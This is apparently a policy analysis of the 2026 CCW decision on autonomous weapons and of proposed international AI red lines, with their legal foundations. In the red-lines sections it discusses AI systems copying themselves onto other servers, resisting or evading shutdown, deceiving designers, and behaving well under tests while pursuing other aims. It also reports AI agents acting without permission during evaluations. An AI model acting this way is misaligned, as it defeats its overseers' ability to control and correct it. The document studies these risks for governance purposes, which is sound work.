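Governments went into the Seventh Review Conference in November with proposals that differed on the kind of text, the deadline and the pace. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the fastest route, with three sessions in 2027 to negotiate a protocol (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the question, proposed a slower one on 23 October.

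| | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A protocol | Draft to the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer (Peru) | A protocol | Draft to the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument whose nature is undecided | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

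The United States argued in a paper of 4 November that states could revise a non-binding text as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratifications. It also argued that well-used autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

The point about revision is fair because software changes faster than treaties do, but the point about speed is weaker. Under the American timetable, governments would have had no first version until the end of 2029, at least a year after either rival draft was due. Once drafted, a protocol would have needed twenty ratifications, so the real gap is smaller than the dates suggest, but five years of meetings still doesn't seem like the quick option.

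### A conference without an agenda

The conference nearly failed over a different dispute. The European Union has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995, and in recent years it has used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. In the week before the conference, Russia refused to accept the agendas of two smaller CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, unless the other parties limited when observers could speak. Both meetings ended without an agenda, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026).

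Russia wanted all observers to speak in a single slot at the end of the day, in a "non-politicised manner". If any state complained of a breach, the whole slot would end. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany objected that one delegation would take over powers that belong to the president. Britain, Panama and the United States also opposed the conditions.

Russia then blocked the agenda of the Review Conference itself when it opened on Monday 16 November, disrupting the first day (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they dropped the opening part of their final declaration because they could not agree on it. They still made a decision on autonomous weapons, which suggests that the formalities matter less when every state is willing to go on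 without them.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The parties settled the wording of that decision in a closed meeting, so most of what is known about it comes from one observer, Løvold. He works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and his account is openly critical of Russia and the United States. The official record confirms the final wording but does not name the states that objected.

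Schialer's proposal had the support of a clear majority early in the week, and about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline. The text then changed step by step:

| When | What the parties would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate | A binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate", both in square brackets, the diplomats' mark for wording not yet agreed | A "protocol", or an "instrument or instruments" |
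| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law and develop new rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
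| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument |

Supporters of a treaty made nearly all of these concessions, hoping to win over Russia and the United States. Some concessions produced wording that nobody could explain. Løvold writes, for example, that delegates did not seem to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached.

By two in the morning, the text no longer committed anyone to a binding result. Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and the parties deleted both. Deleting "prohibitions and restrictions" removed the two-tier structure from the mandate.

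### The mandate and how people judged it

The Group of Governmental Experts has until the 2028 annual meeting to produce, by consensus, a text that sets out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. The group will also consider whether that law needs codifying or developing. Its report must recommend what legal form the text should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. It will meet for ten days a year, starting with sessions on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027. The parties also approved the elements from the September report as the starting point, and added one full-time post to the small unit that supports the convention.

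Supporters of the outcome can point to some progress. The 2023 mandate only let the experts list the elements of an instrument, but now they must write the instrument itself, in two years rather than three. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though she conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, ABC News reported. Negotiators told reporters that the deal was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament still works, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the coming work would establish which weapons humanitarian law prohibits and which it allows subject to regulation, according to *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

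Thöni's description matches the two-tier approach almost word for word, even though the parties had just deleted "prohibitions and restrictions" from the text. The mandate neither bars the experts from sorting weapons this way nor requires them to.

Campaigners were much harsher. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Beatrice Fihn of Lex International described it as "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Human Rights Watch said the conference had failed to keep pace with the technology. The ICRC, usually more restrained, regretted a missed opportunity but saw the large majority in favour of negotiations as a strong signal.

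The wording of earlier mandates favours the campaigners' reading. In 2021 the parties told the same group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Five years later they kept the verb and the consensus rule but replaced "possible measures" with "an instrument", which is a real but small gain for five years of talks.

### Why the parties did not agree to negotiate

Some states reject any binding rule, states disagree about what the tiers should contain, and the CCW lets a single government block all the others. Each of these could explain the outcome, and the lesson people draw depends on which one they blame.

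The evidence for outright opposition is strong. The United States said in writing that it wanted a non-binding text, and both it and Russia voted against the October resolution, even though the resolution did not specify a binding one. Russia went further and refused the word "negotiate" after the others had given up the commitment to a protocol. Delegates in the corridors said that Russia's head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. This account is hearsay, but it fits what Russia did.

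The same governments have also become reluctant to make voluntary commitments. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding plan at a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul. Hiebert reports that at the next summit, in Spain, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed one, and that China, Israel, Russia and the United States did not. These states therefore object to more than the legal form.

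The United States accepted a 2028 report, three years earlier than it had proposed, and a mandate that does not rule out a protocol. It probably gave up little by doing so, since the group can recommend a protocol only by consensus, though the concession may be a sign of flexibility.

Disagreement over the contents of the tiers explains the September report better than it explains the November decision. The experts could not agree on what to prohibit, and they cut the language that would have supported stricter bans. At the conference, the parties argued over whether a new text should mainly "clarify" existing law or add to it. But they did not have to settle either question to agree on a mandate to negotiate. The seven states named no particular ban in their proposal and argued that negotiators should deal with the open questions. At least seventy parties were willing to start negotiating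 on those terms, although they do not all agree on where the lines should go.

A government that wants no treaty can also oppose one by disputing its clauses. It is hard to tell whether the American position on predictability is an example of this. In the draft articles of 2023, the United States and its partners proposed to prohibit weapons whose effects users could not reasonably anticipate or control. Three years later, the United States was among the states that weakened a text, and the references to predictability were removed from it. Human Rights Watch does not say which state asked for which cut, so the United States may not have asked for this one. If it did, it backed away from something close to its own earlier proposal.

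The regulated tier did not win over the states it was meant to attract, those that want to keep most autonomous weapons. In September Russia and the United States accepted a report containing most of that tier, but in November they would not agree to negotiate a binding version.

The decision rule is the easiest of the three to document. A majority of the parties wanted negotiations, and under majority voting Schialer's proposal would probably have passed. The agenda dispute shows the rule's effect even more clearly, because it had nothing to do with autonomous weapons. Russia was angry about what the EU said on Ukraine, and almost every state that spoke, including the United States, disagreed with Russia but could not overrule it. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW has drifted from an aspiration to "a requirement without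 which action is impossible". According to ThePrint, the group's chair said in March 2026 that getting consensus was a challenge even on non-binding elements.

The consensus rule and the opposition of two or three states are together enough to explain why there is no negotiating mandate, even without the dispute over the tiers. The rule would not have blocked a mandate if no state had objected, and the objecting states would have lost a vote. A vote would have solved only part of the problem, however, because a protocol binds only the states that accept it. Russia and the United States could have lost the vote in Geneva and gone on building the same weapons.

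## What the AI red lines would prohibit

Negotiators in Geneva provisionally agreed on what an autonomous weapon is before disagreeing about which ones to ban. The campaign for AI red lines is at an earlier stage. Its supporters broadly agree on the outcomes they want to rule out, but most of their red lines do not yet describe an act that an inspector could recognise.

### Two lists of examples

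In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing as part of a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, gain undue power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines. The series' own page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists among the signatories Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award for computer science, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. On the second day the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation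 on AI Red Lines*.

When the Global Call appeared eighteen months later, the statement that people signed contained no list of red lines, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. Many of its signatories had also signed the Beijing list. The organisers offer ten examples on the campaign's website, six on uses of AI and four on AI behaviours, but endorse none of them. This lets people who disagree about self-replication sign the same call, but it leaves a government willing to agree with no text to agree to. Nobody has offered the wording below as a treaty draft, so it is best read as a first attempt.

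| Subject | Global Call (examples) | IDAIS (Beijing, 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and self-improvement | No developing or deploying of systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization" | No system may have the ability to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance" |
| Weapons of mass destruction | No deploying of systems "that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction" or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons | No system may "substantially increase" people's ability to design such weapons, or violate the same conventions |
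| Shutdown | No developing of systems "that cannot be immediately terminated if meaningful human control over them is lost" | No such line |

Neither list names who must obey it, but under both plans the rules would apply to companies through their governments. The scientists wrote about what "no AI system" should do, but a machine cannot hold a legal duty. Their enforcement plan would require developers to register large models and training runs with their governments and show convincingly that their systems will not cross a line. The organisers of the Global Call want states to agree on a treaty and then pass national laws that license and audit companies.

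A treaty could also bind the governments themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty in which each party promises not to develop or deploy AI that far exceeds human abilities, and to prevent anyone within its jurisdiction from doing so. Without the first promise, a government could stop its companies from building such a system while building one itself.

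The lists also don't specify whether a ban would cover an object, a use of it, or a capability, meaning something a system can do even if no one has it do so. The blinding-laser protocol bans an object that inspectors can recognise from its design. The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people covers a use as well as a design. Most of the AI red lines on behaviour would ban capabilities, which no part of the CCW does in quite the same way.

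### The workshops and the Athens Roundtable

The organisers left the definitions to later talks and have since begun some of those talks. In six months they held six workshops across New York, London, Singapore, Delhi and France. The Global Call for AI Red Lines lists representatives of the EU, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada, Denmark and UNESCO among the participants, along with researchers from frontier AI companies "in both the US and the East". It mentions no officials from the American or Chinese governments.

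The London event is the best documented. At the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, a recurring conference, 76 experts from 16 countries met behind closed doors on 4 December 2025. They came from governments, AI companies, universities and campaign groups, and included staff of national AI safety institutes and of the OECD. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* recounts how they named risks that nobody should ever permit and then discussed how to define and enforce a red line for each. The risks fell into seven domains:

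- large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety
- loss of control
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- offensive cyber capabilities
- autonomous control of critical infrastructure
- autonomous weapons and military escalation
- human rights and justice

The organisers report that the same six domains "surfaced independently" across all six workshops: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, and children's safety. "Independently" is probably too strong, because the campaign convened the workshops and its published examples already included a counterpart to each domain.

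People who agree on a domain may also disagree on what to ban within it. SIPRI's experts split evenly on autonomous attacks on soldiers, even when considering a specific weapon. The Future Society presents the Athens participants' red lines as ideas that "gathered notable support" without full consensus. The participants spoke without attribution, so outsiders can't tell whether a company or a government backed a given line.

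### Copying itself without permission

Read literally, the Global Call's example would ban companies from having a system that could copy itself without permission, from development onwards, even if the system never did so.

The capability to self-replicate is harder to define. Any program can copy a file, but to replicate in the sense that worries people, an AI system has to get hold of its own weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), find another computer, install itself there and keep running. Whether it can do this depends partly on its skills and partly on the security around it. Banning the skills would come close to banning competent system administration, since people use the same skills to set up ordinary servers. Banning weak security would burden developers less, but inspectors would then have to judge a company's security as well as its model.

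The evidence of a breach would depend on what the red line prohibits. Before release, evaluators could test whether a model can copy itself by asking it to do so in a sealed environment. They could test the security around its weights by having the model, or human attackers, try to extract them. The clearest evidence would be a copy running on a computer without the owner's consent, but by then the ban would have failed.

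The scientists in Beijing proposed a stricter rule than the Global Call's example. Their rule requires human "assistance" as well as approval, and it counts "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities" as a form of copying. Suppose a company's managers approve a fully automated process in which AI systems design and train their successor. The process would satisfy the Global Call's example because it has explicit human authorisation, but it would break the Beijing rule because no person assisted.

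Hardly anyone wants AI systems to replicate themselves without authorisation, which makes a ban politically easier. The World Economic Forum (2025) also lists unauthorised self-replication among the behaviours that AI systems must not engage in. The weapons that the CCW has banned were similar, in that states had shown no military interest in them. Self-improvement is different because better AI is what the companies sell. The two lists therefore combine, in one red line, a prohibition that most governments and companies could accept with one that would require some of them to give up a great deal.

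### Helping to make weapons of mass destruction

Most governments have already renounced biological and chemical weapons by treaty, whereas they share no such prohibition for self-replication. Several Athens participants wanted to attach the AI red line on these weapons to the existing treaties instead of negotiating a new treaty. But the red line would apply at an earlier stage than the treaties' ban on the weapons, by prohibiting general-purpose AI systems from helping people who might build them.

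The texts describe that help differently. The Global Call would prohibit deploying a system that "facilitates" development of the weapons, which a good chemistry tutor does to some degree. The scientists set a higher threshold with "substantially increase". Participants in Athens discussed a third version, which would forbid the system from producing answers that could assist malicious actors. A company could comply by filtering the answers of a model that still had the knowledge.

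Prohibiting only "deploying" also leaves a gap, because a company could train such a model and keep it for its own use, and a thief or an employee might still gain access to it. The scientists' wording covers a system once it exists, even if its developer hasn't released it. Read strictly, both texts would prohibit a nuclear-armed state from using AI to design its own warheads, which such states would be unlikely to accept.

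To show a breach, someone has to measure how much the system helps. The Athens participants recommended "uplift studies", in which researchers compare what people achieve alone, with AI assistance, and with AI doing all the work. They proposed these studies for manipulation, but the design also suits weapons. Researchers could not let anyone finish a real weapon, so they would have to measure steps towards one and infer the rest. They would also need a numerical threshold. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop about estimating such risks, notes that phrases like "meaningful uplift" describe the right concern but lack the quantities needed for consistent enforcement. According to the Global Call, the organisation that oversees the chemical weapons ban has begun listing ways people could misuse AI, which starts to define the acts but not the quantities.

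The ICRC's proposed test for autonomous weapons is a closer parallel here than the blinding-laser protocol. The test depends on whether people can predict a weapon's effects, regardless of what its designers intended. The protocol fits AI poorly because its ban depends on what a laser was designed to do. No leading AI company designs a model to help with nerve agents. A model's ability to help is a side effect of training it to be good at chemistry, so a ban that depended on the maker's purpose would miss nearly every case. Several of the states with the strongest militaries resisted the ICRC's test.

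### Systems that nobody can shut down

The Global Call takes its shutdown example from the "termination principle" in the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 text that hundreds of experts supported. The original principle requires whoever runs an AI system to shut it down once meaningful human control is no longer possible. The campaign turned this into a ban on developing systems that people could not shut down. The ban applies earlier, but developers would have to prove that a system can be shut down, whereas the original requires an action that operators can take.

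The scientists' list has no such line, but three of its items cover ways a shutdown could fail. A system that has copied itself elsewhere keeps running after its operators switch off the original. A system that has gained power or deceived its designers may keep them from trying to shut it down.

The scope of the ban depends on what counts as a "system". If it means the model, the wording would forbid publishing the weights of any model, even a harmless one, because developers cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. If it means one running copy, the ban would catch very little today, because the operator can usually shut that copy down. The drafters presumably meant something in between, such as systems able to resist their operators, and they would have to specify this.

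Evaluators can test for resistance, and one government already does something close to it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that government agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales must apply to AI they adopt. It includes the question of whether a system "can be shut down without resistance". Passing such a test is weak evidence, however. The Athens participants warned that a system could behave well under testing while pursuing other aims in the background, and that current monitoring tools might then miss the breach.

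China would ban an autonomous weapon only if it has five characteristics, one of which is the lack of an off switch. The Geneva experts' report requires a way to stop a weapon only "where feasible". So states have so far treated the off switch as a matter for the regulated tier. The AI campaign proposes to ban AI systems outright if they lack one, with no exception for cases where stopping them is difficult.

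The jurisdictions that have rules on loss of control do not describe it in the same way. Schwab and colleagues found four versions in their sample:

| Where | What the rule addresses |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | AI that hurts or deceives people autonomously |
| New South Wales | Limits on self-replication, and real-time off switches |
| India | Human approval for critical autonomous actions |
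| European Union | A developer's duty not to proceed |

None of them shares a threshold or a trigger with another.

### Autonomous weapons as an AI red line

The Global Call would also prohibit deploying and using weapon systems that kill people "without meaningful human control and clear human accountability". This is narrower than the treaty Stop Killer Robots wants, because it covers only killing and leaves out development. It also doesn't define "meaningful human control", the most disputed phrase in the weapons debate.

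The Athens version goes much further. Participants discussed requiring explicit human confirmation before any lethal engagement. A weapon that waits for confirmation is not autonomous by the ICRC's definition, so this rule would ban lethal autonomous weapons altogether. Participants also discussed barring any AI system that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants or assess proportionality. Humanitarian law assigns those judgements to the commander. A ship's missile defence system cannot assess proportionality, yet every proposal in Geneva would allow it.

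Several participants pointed to the existing UN talks as the main venue for this red line, while others worried that the talks would stall or weaken it. Eleven months later, the talks both stalled and weakened the red line.

### Banning uses and banning capabilities

National law is one indication of which kind of ban governments find easier to write. Schwab and colleagues examined rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Of the 127 prohibitions they found, 90 cover uses, 24 cover capabilities and 13 cover outcomes. About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. Only one provision prohibits help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none prohibits offensive cyber capabilities.

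The AI campaign's most distinctive red lines concern what a system might be able to do. This is awkward for the campaign because governments have much more experience forbidding actions than forbidding a company to make something because of its possible capabilities. None of the 127 provisions sets a capability level at which it takes effect.

One advantage of banning capabilities is that evaluators can test for them before release, whereas authorities can enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it. With engineered pathogens, that may be too late. But more than half of the prohibitions don't specify who would detect a breach. The problem is most common among the absolute bans, 27 of 39 of which include no means of detection. Conditional bans tend to be part of systems that already have inspectors.

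The six domains on which the workshops converged also leave out human rights and justice, one of the seven domains from Athens. As a result, most of the sample's binding bans under that heading, such as the EU's ban on scraping facial images, fit none of the six, although the Global Call still gives mass surveillance as an example.

The sample excludes the United States and China, where companies build most frontier models, and leaves out military rules. One of the paper's authors works at The Future Society, which helps run the campaign, though the findings don't reflect well on the campaign.

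### The turn to recursive self-improvement

During 2026 the campaign's organisers and several of their allies gave priority to a red line on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little or no human direction. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies urged the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but did not ask for a pause. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that in September Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for international red lines and for independent verification to replace self-reporting. He also asked companies to limit recursive self-improvement.

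On 24 September 2026, a year after the Global Call, two of its organisers joined with AI Safety Connect, which holds international meetings on AI safety, to publish a new demand. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". At present, the signatories write, companies set, measure and judge their own limits. They want governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that somebody independent verifies. Three further demands support the first:

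- An independent authority should be able to enforce the rules, and developers should have to demonstrate to it that their most capable systems are safe, including systems they use only internally.
- Auditors should decide the scope of tests and incident investigations, and be free to publish what they find.
- Companies should report serious incidents quickly, and governments should prepare an international response, including ways to shut systems down.

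By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed, including the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. Its policy director argued the same day that companies should limit AI self-improvement immediately, and that governments should invest in hardware to verify a later deal between China and the United States (Brakel 2026, *We must pressure AI companies*).

The argument for putting this line first is that all the other risks take time to address, and self-improvement would use up that time. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that in 18 of 25 interviews with researchers, automated AI research came up as something that would make every other AI risk worse.

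The new demand closes a gap in the Global Call's example, which forbade self-improvement only without human authorisation. The companies likely to attempt self-improvement would authorise it themselves. The new demand also deals with a weakness of banning deployment alone, which could miss the systems that matter most. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected companies to release them.

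The demand still lacks a definition. Participants in Athens observed that AI already helps to train and improve other AI, and that progress is continuous, so any threshold would look arbitrary. Some wanted an outright ban on "online learning", in which a system updates its own weights in real time. When SIPRI's experts considered weapons, this was the feature they came closest to banning. Such a ban would be fairly clear, but it would not cover a company that uses AI to design a successor and then trains it in the ordinary way.

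Limits that are easier to measure have other problems. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of an agreement that would cap computer code at 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research skill. An inspector with enough access could check both. But the cap on code would also weaken ordinary programming assistants, and a developer might reach the prohibited ability with less code than the drafters expected. One interviewee said that, in general, the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger that prompted it.

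Other interviewees doubted that anyone could verify or enforce such a rule, or feared that a line drawn too early would block useful work. Five clearly preferred transparency, such as compulsory reporting and monitoring, to fixed thresholds. The September statement already includes some of what they asked for.

The scientists behind the Beijing list have not made the same shift. At their 2026 meeting in London, they prioritized cyberattacks and biological misuse and described loss of control as one of the challenges ahead, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

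A limit that lasts "until it can be done safely" is also a different kind of rule from the prohibitions on weapons. Nobody proposes lifting the ban on blinding lasers once they become safer. The September demand would allow self-improvement once it is safe, which puts self-improvement in what the weapons debate calls the regulated tier. Governments would still have to decide who judges when it is safe.

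## What law each prohibition can rest on

Campaigners who want to ban a weapon can start from rules that nearly every government claims to follow. Those rules provide a test for which weapons to ban. Because states have already accepted them as duties, a delegate who objects has to explain why a weapon that breaks them should stay legal. The rules also usually come with a forum, since states meet regularly on the treaties they have joined. The proposed AI red lines differ widely in how much existing law supports them. There is a great deal of law on biological and chemical weapons, and almost none on recursive self-improvement, which the campaign now puts first.

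### The law behind the weapons bans

The legal case for limits on autonomous weapons rests mostly on Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. States wrote it partly because warfare had changed. Human Rights Watch points out that the previous major rules dated from 1907, before aerial bombing.

Article 51 of the protocol forbids indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, if the weapon cannot be directed at one, or if the weapon's effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires. The main legal tests for the prohibition tier come from the last two conditions, which concern the weapon itself. The ICRC's predictability test, for instance, comes from the condition about effects. Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions, including in their choice of weapon. The regulated tier's limits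 on time, area and targets are meant to specify what that duty requires when the weapon selects the target.

Article 36 gets less attention but comes closer to what AI campaigners want. It requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The review must happen before anyone uses the weapon, rather like the tests that campaigners want for AI models before release. But each state reviews its own weapons by its own methods and does not have to publish the results, and few have said publicly that they do these reviews regularly.

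When no treaty covers a case, lawyers turn to the Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it in 1899. The version in Additional Protocol I says that people remain under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Opponents of blinding lasers invoked the clause in the 1990s, and Human Rights Watch relies on it against autonomous weapons that target people. Lawyers disagree about whether it can make a weapon illegal on its own. In 1996 the International Court of Justice praised it as a way to deal with rapid changes in military technology, but did not conclude from it that nuclear weapons were illegal in every case.

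Even this basis is incomplete, because the United States, Israel and India, three of the five military powers that matter most to a treaty, never ratified Additional Protocol I. They are still bound by customary law, the rules that apply to all states because states generally follow them as law, and distinction is one of those rules. The CCW is a close fit for this law because its full title refers to weapons that are "excessively injurious" or have "indiscriminate effects", so an argument that a weapon is indiscriminate already falls within the convention's subject.

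The red line on autonomous weapons can use all of this. The others have to find their law elsewhere.

### Weapons of mass destruction

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbid member states from ever developing, producing or keeping such weapons. Nearly every state has joined both. But the main treaty on nuclear weapons lets five states keep theirs, so a red line covering all "weapons of mass destruction" would rest on two total bans and one partial ban.

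The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention both ban according to purpose, because the same bacterium can make a weapon or a vaccine and many poisons have ordinary industrial uses. Anyone writing rules for general-purpose AI faces a similar problem. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, without listing specific germs. A laboratory may therefore keep a flask of anthrax to test a vaccine, but not a tonne of it. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

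Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion, and it has remained useful. The ban covered the Novichok nerve agent that attackers used in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, even though the chemical was not on any of the convention's lists.

But the criterion doesn't work for AI models. The amount of a chemical often reveals its purpose, because nobody needs a tonne of nerve agent for research. A model has no comparable quantity. The same weights can help a student study for an exam or help a poisoner make poison, and they are very easy to copy. A rule about purpose, like the one in the blinding-laser ban, would miss nearly every commercial model. The conventions therefore provide a duty that states have accepted, but not a usable test for the red line.

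They also bind states, whereas the red line has to reach companies. A third instrument closes part of that gap. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1540, which requires all UN members to pass laws against private persons and groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction. The three instruments treat help differently:

| Instrument | Rule on helping others | Would it reach a company that releases a model? |
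|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Parties may not help any state, group of states or international organisation to make the weapons | Hardly. A model is not a germ, a toxin or equipment designed to use one |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Parties may not help "anyone", and must extend the ban to people and companies under their jurisdiction | Perhaps, if the company knew what it was helping with |
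| Resolution 1540 | All UN members must outlaw assisting or financing private actors who seek the weapons | Perhaps, on the same condition |

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model, and a small group later uses the model to work out how to make a nerve agent. The group has committed a crime almost anywhere. Whether the company has also committed one depends mainly on what it knew. The US statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, applies to people who act "knowingly", and a company that merely knows its model is good at chemistry has not knowingly helped anyone in particular.

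That condition gives companies a reason not to test their models. A company that tested its model, found that it gave substantial help with nerve agents and released it anyway would be closer to breaking the law than a company that never ran the test. A red line that only extended existing law to AI would keep this incentive, so it would also need to include a duty to test.

Resolution 1540 offers another possible legal basis, because it requires states to secure and control "related materials". These include technology on a country's own control lists that could be used to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A government that put the weights of certain models on its export control list would arguably bring them under the resolution. The United States came close to doing this in January 2025, when it issued a rule on exports of the most advanced model weights, but it withdrew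 the rule that May, before companies had to comply. The rule also exempted published weights, which worry people most.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation in The Hague with its own inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention is little more than a text and has no inspectors, although many AI safety researchers worry more about engineered pathogens than about chemicals. Attaching the red line to existing treaties, as some participants in the Athens Roundtable wanted, would therefore give it much stronger institutional support on chemical weapons than on biological ones.

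### Looking for a basis on loss of control

No treaty prohibits self-replication or loss of control. The only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024, and Schwab and colleagues found that it mentions neither loss of control nor help with weapons of mass destruction. Drafters would have to argue from general duties that states owe to each other and to people.

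Weapons law does offer one analogy, since fear of losing control was among the reasons for banning biological and chemical weapons. Human Rights Watch cites a 1969 report by the UN Secretary-General, which noted that once such agents were in the air, control depended on how well anyone could predict the weather. The General Assembly then condemned the weapons partly because their effects were "often uncontrollable and unpredictable". A germ that spreads from person to person is probably the closest thing in arms control to a program that copies itself from computer to computer.

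The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs as weapons. If a pathogen escapes from a vaccine laboratory, the laboratory's government has not broken the convention, however many people fall ill. An AI system that escaped from a company would be a similar case, since nobody would have meant it as a weapon.

#### Harm across borders

The better substitute is the duty to prevent harm to other countries. In the classic case, fumes from a private company's smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms in Washington State, and in 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible. It ruled that no state may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held more generally that states may not knowingly allow their territory to be used for acts that violate the rights of other states.

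Lawyers now describe this as a duty of due diligence. It requires a state to take reasonable care, not to guarantee that nothing goes wrong. An analysis in Just Security applies this duty to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to the analysis, international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow others to develop or deploy such agents on their territory, and to try to prevent harm to companies and individuals abroad as well as to other states.

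If a model escaped from a developer in one country, copied itself onto rented servers in a second, and shut down hospital computers in a third, due diligence would in principle handle the case reasonably well. The third country could ask what the first had done to make its developers secure their models, and a country with no rules at all would have a weak answer. It could ask the second country whether it acted once it knew what was happening.

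The duty has three weaknesses as a basis for a red line. First, the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, limited its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm to harm caused by an activity's "physical consequences". That covers fumes but may not cover a program that arrives over the internet. Second, states have never turned those articles into a treaty. Third, each government will interpret "reasonable care" in its own favour, which a specific prohibition is supposed to prevent.

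The 2001 articles do help in one respect, because they require states to guard against a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of lesser harm. That requirement fits the argument about loss of control better than most legal standards do.

Knowledge matters here too, because a state can hardly take care against a danger it has no reason to expect. Claiming ignorance has become harder since July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers published accounts of AI agents acting without permission against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues.

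AI industry leaders have also issued warnings about AI. In September 2026, Harold Hongju Koh, the US State Department's chief lawyer from 2009 to 2013, and Beatrice Walton, who teaches at Yale Law School, argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that these warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. The warnings can also serve as evidence, whichever legal route people prefer, because a government whose leading companies have publicly described a danger cannot easily claim that it was unforeseeable.

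Koh has some experience of working without a treaty. During the pandemic he helped to found the Oxford Process, a group of international lawyers who issue statements on how existing law applies to cyber operations. More than 100 experts signed each of several statements, on subjects such as health care and elections, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting Human Rights in the Age of AI*, and the group plans to take up AI. Koh explained that the lawyers acted because official efforts to develop such norms had stalled. The method should suit attacks by AI on hospitals or power grids, where there is a good deal of law to restate, better than cases where a company loses control of its own model, where there is much less.

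#### Who answers for the machine

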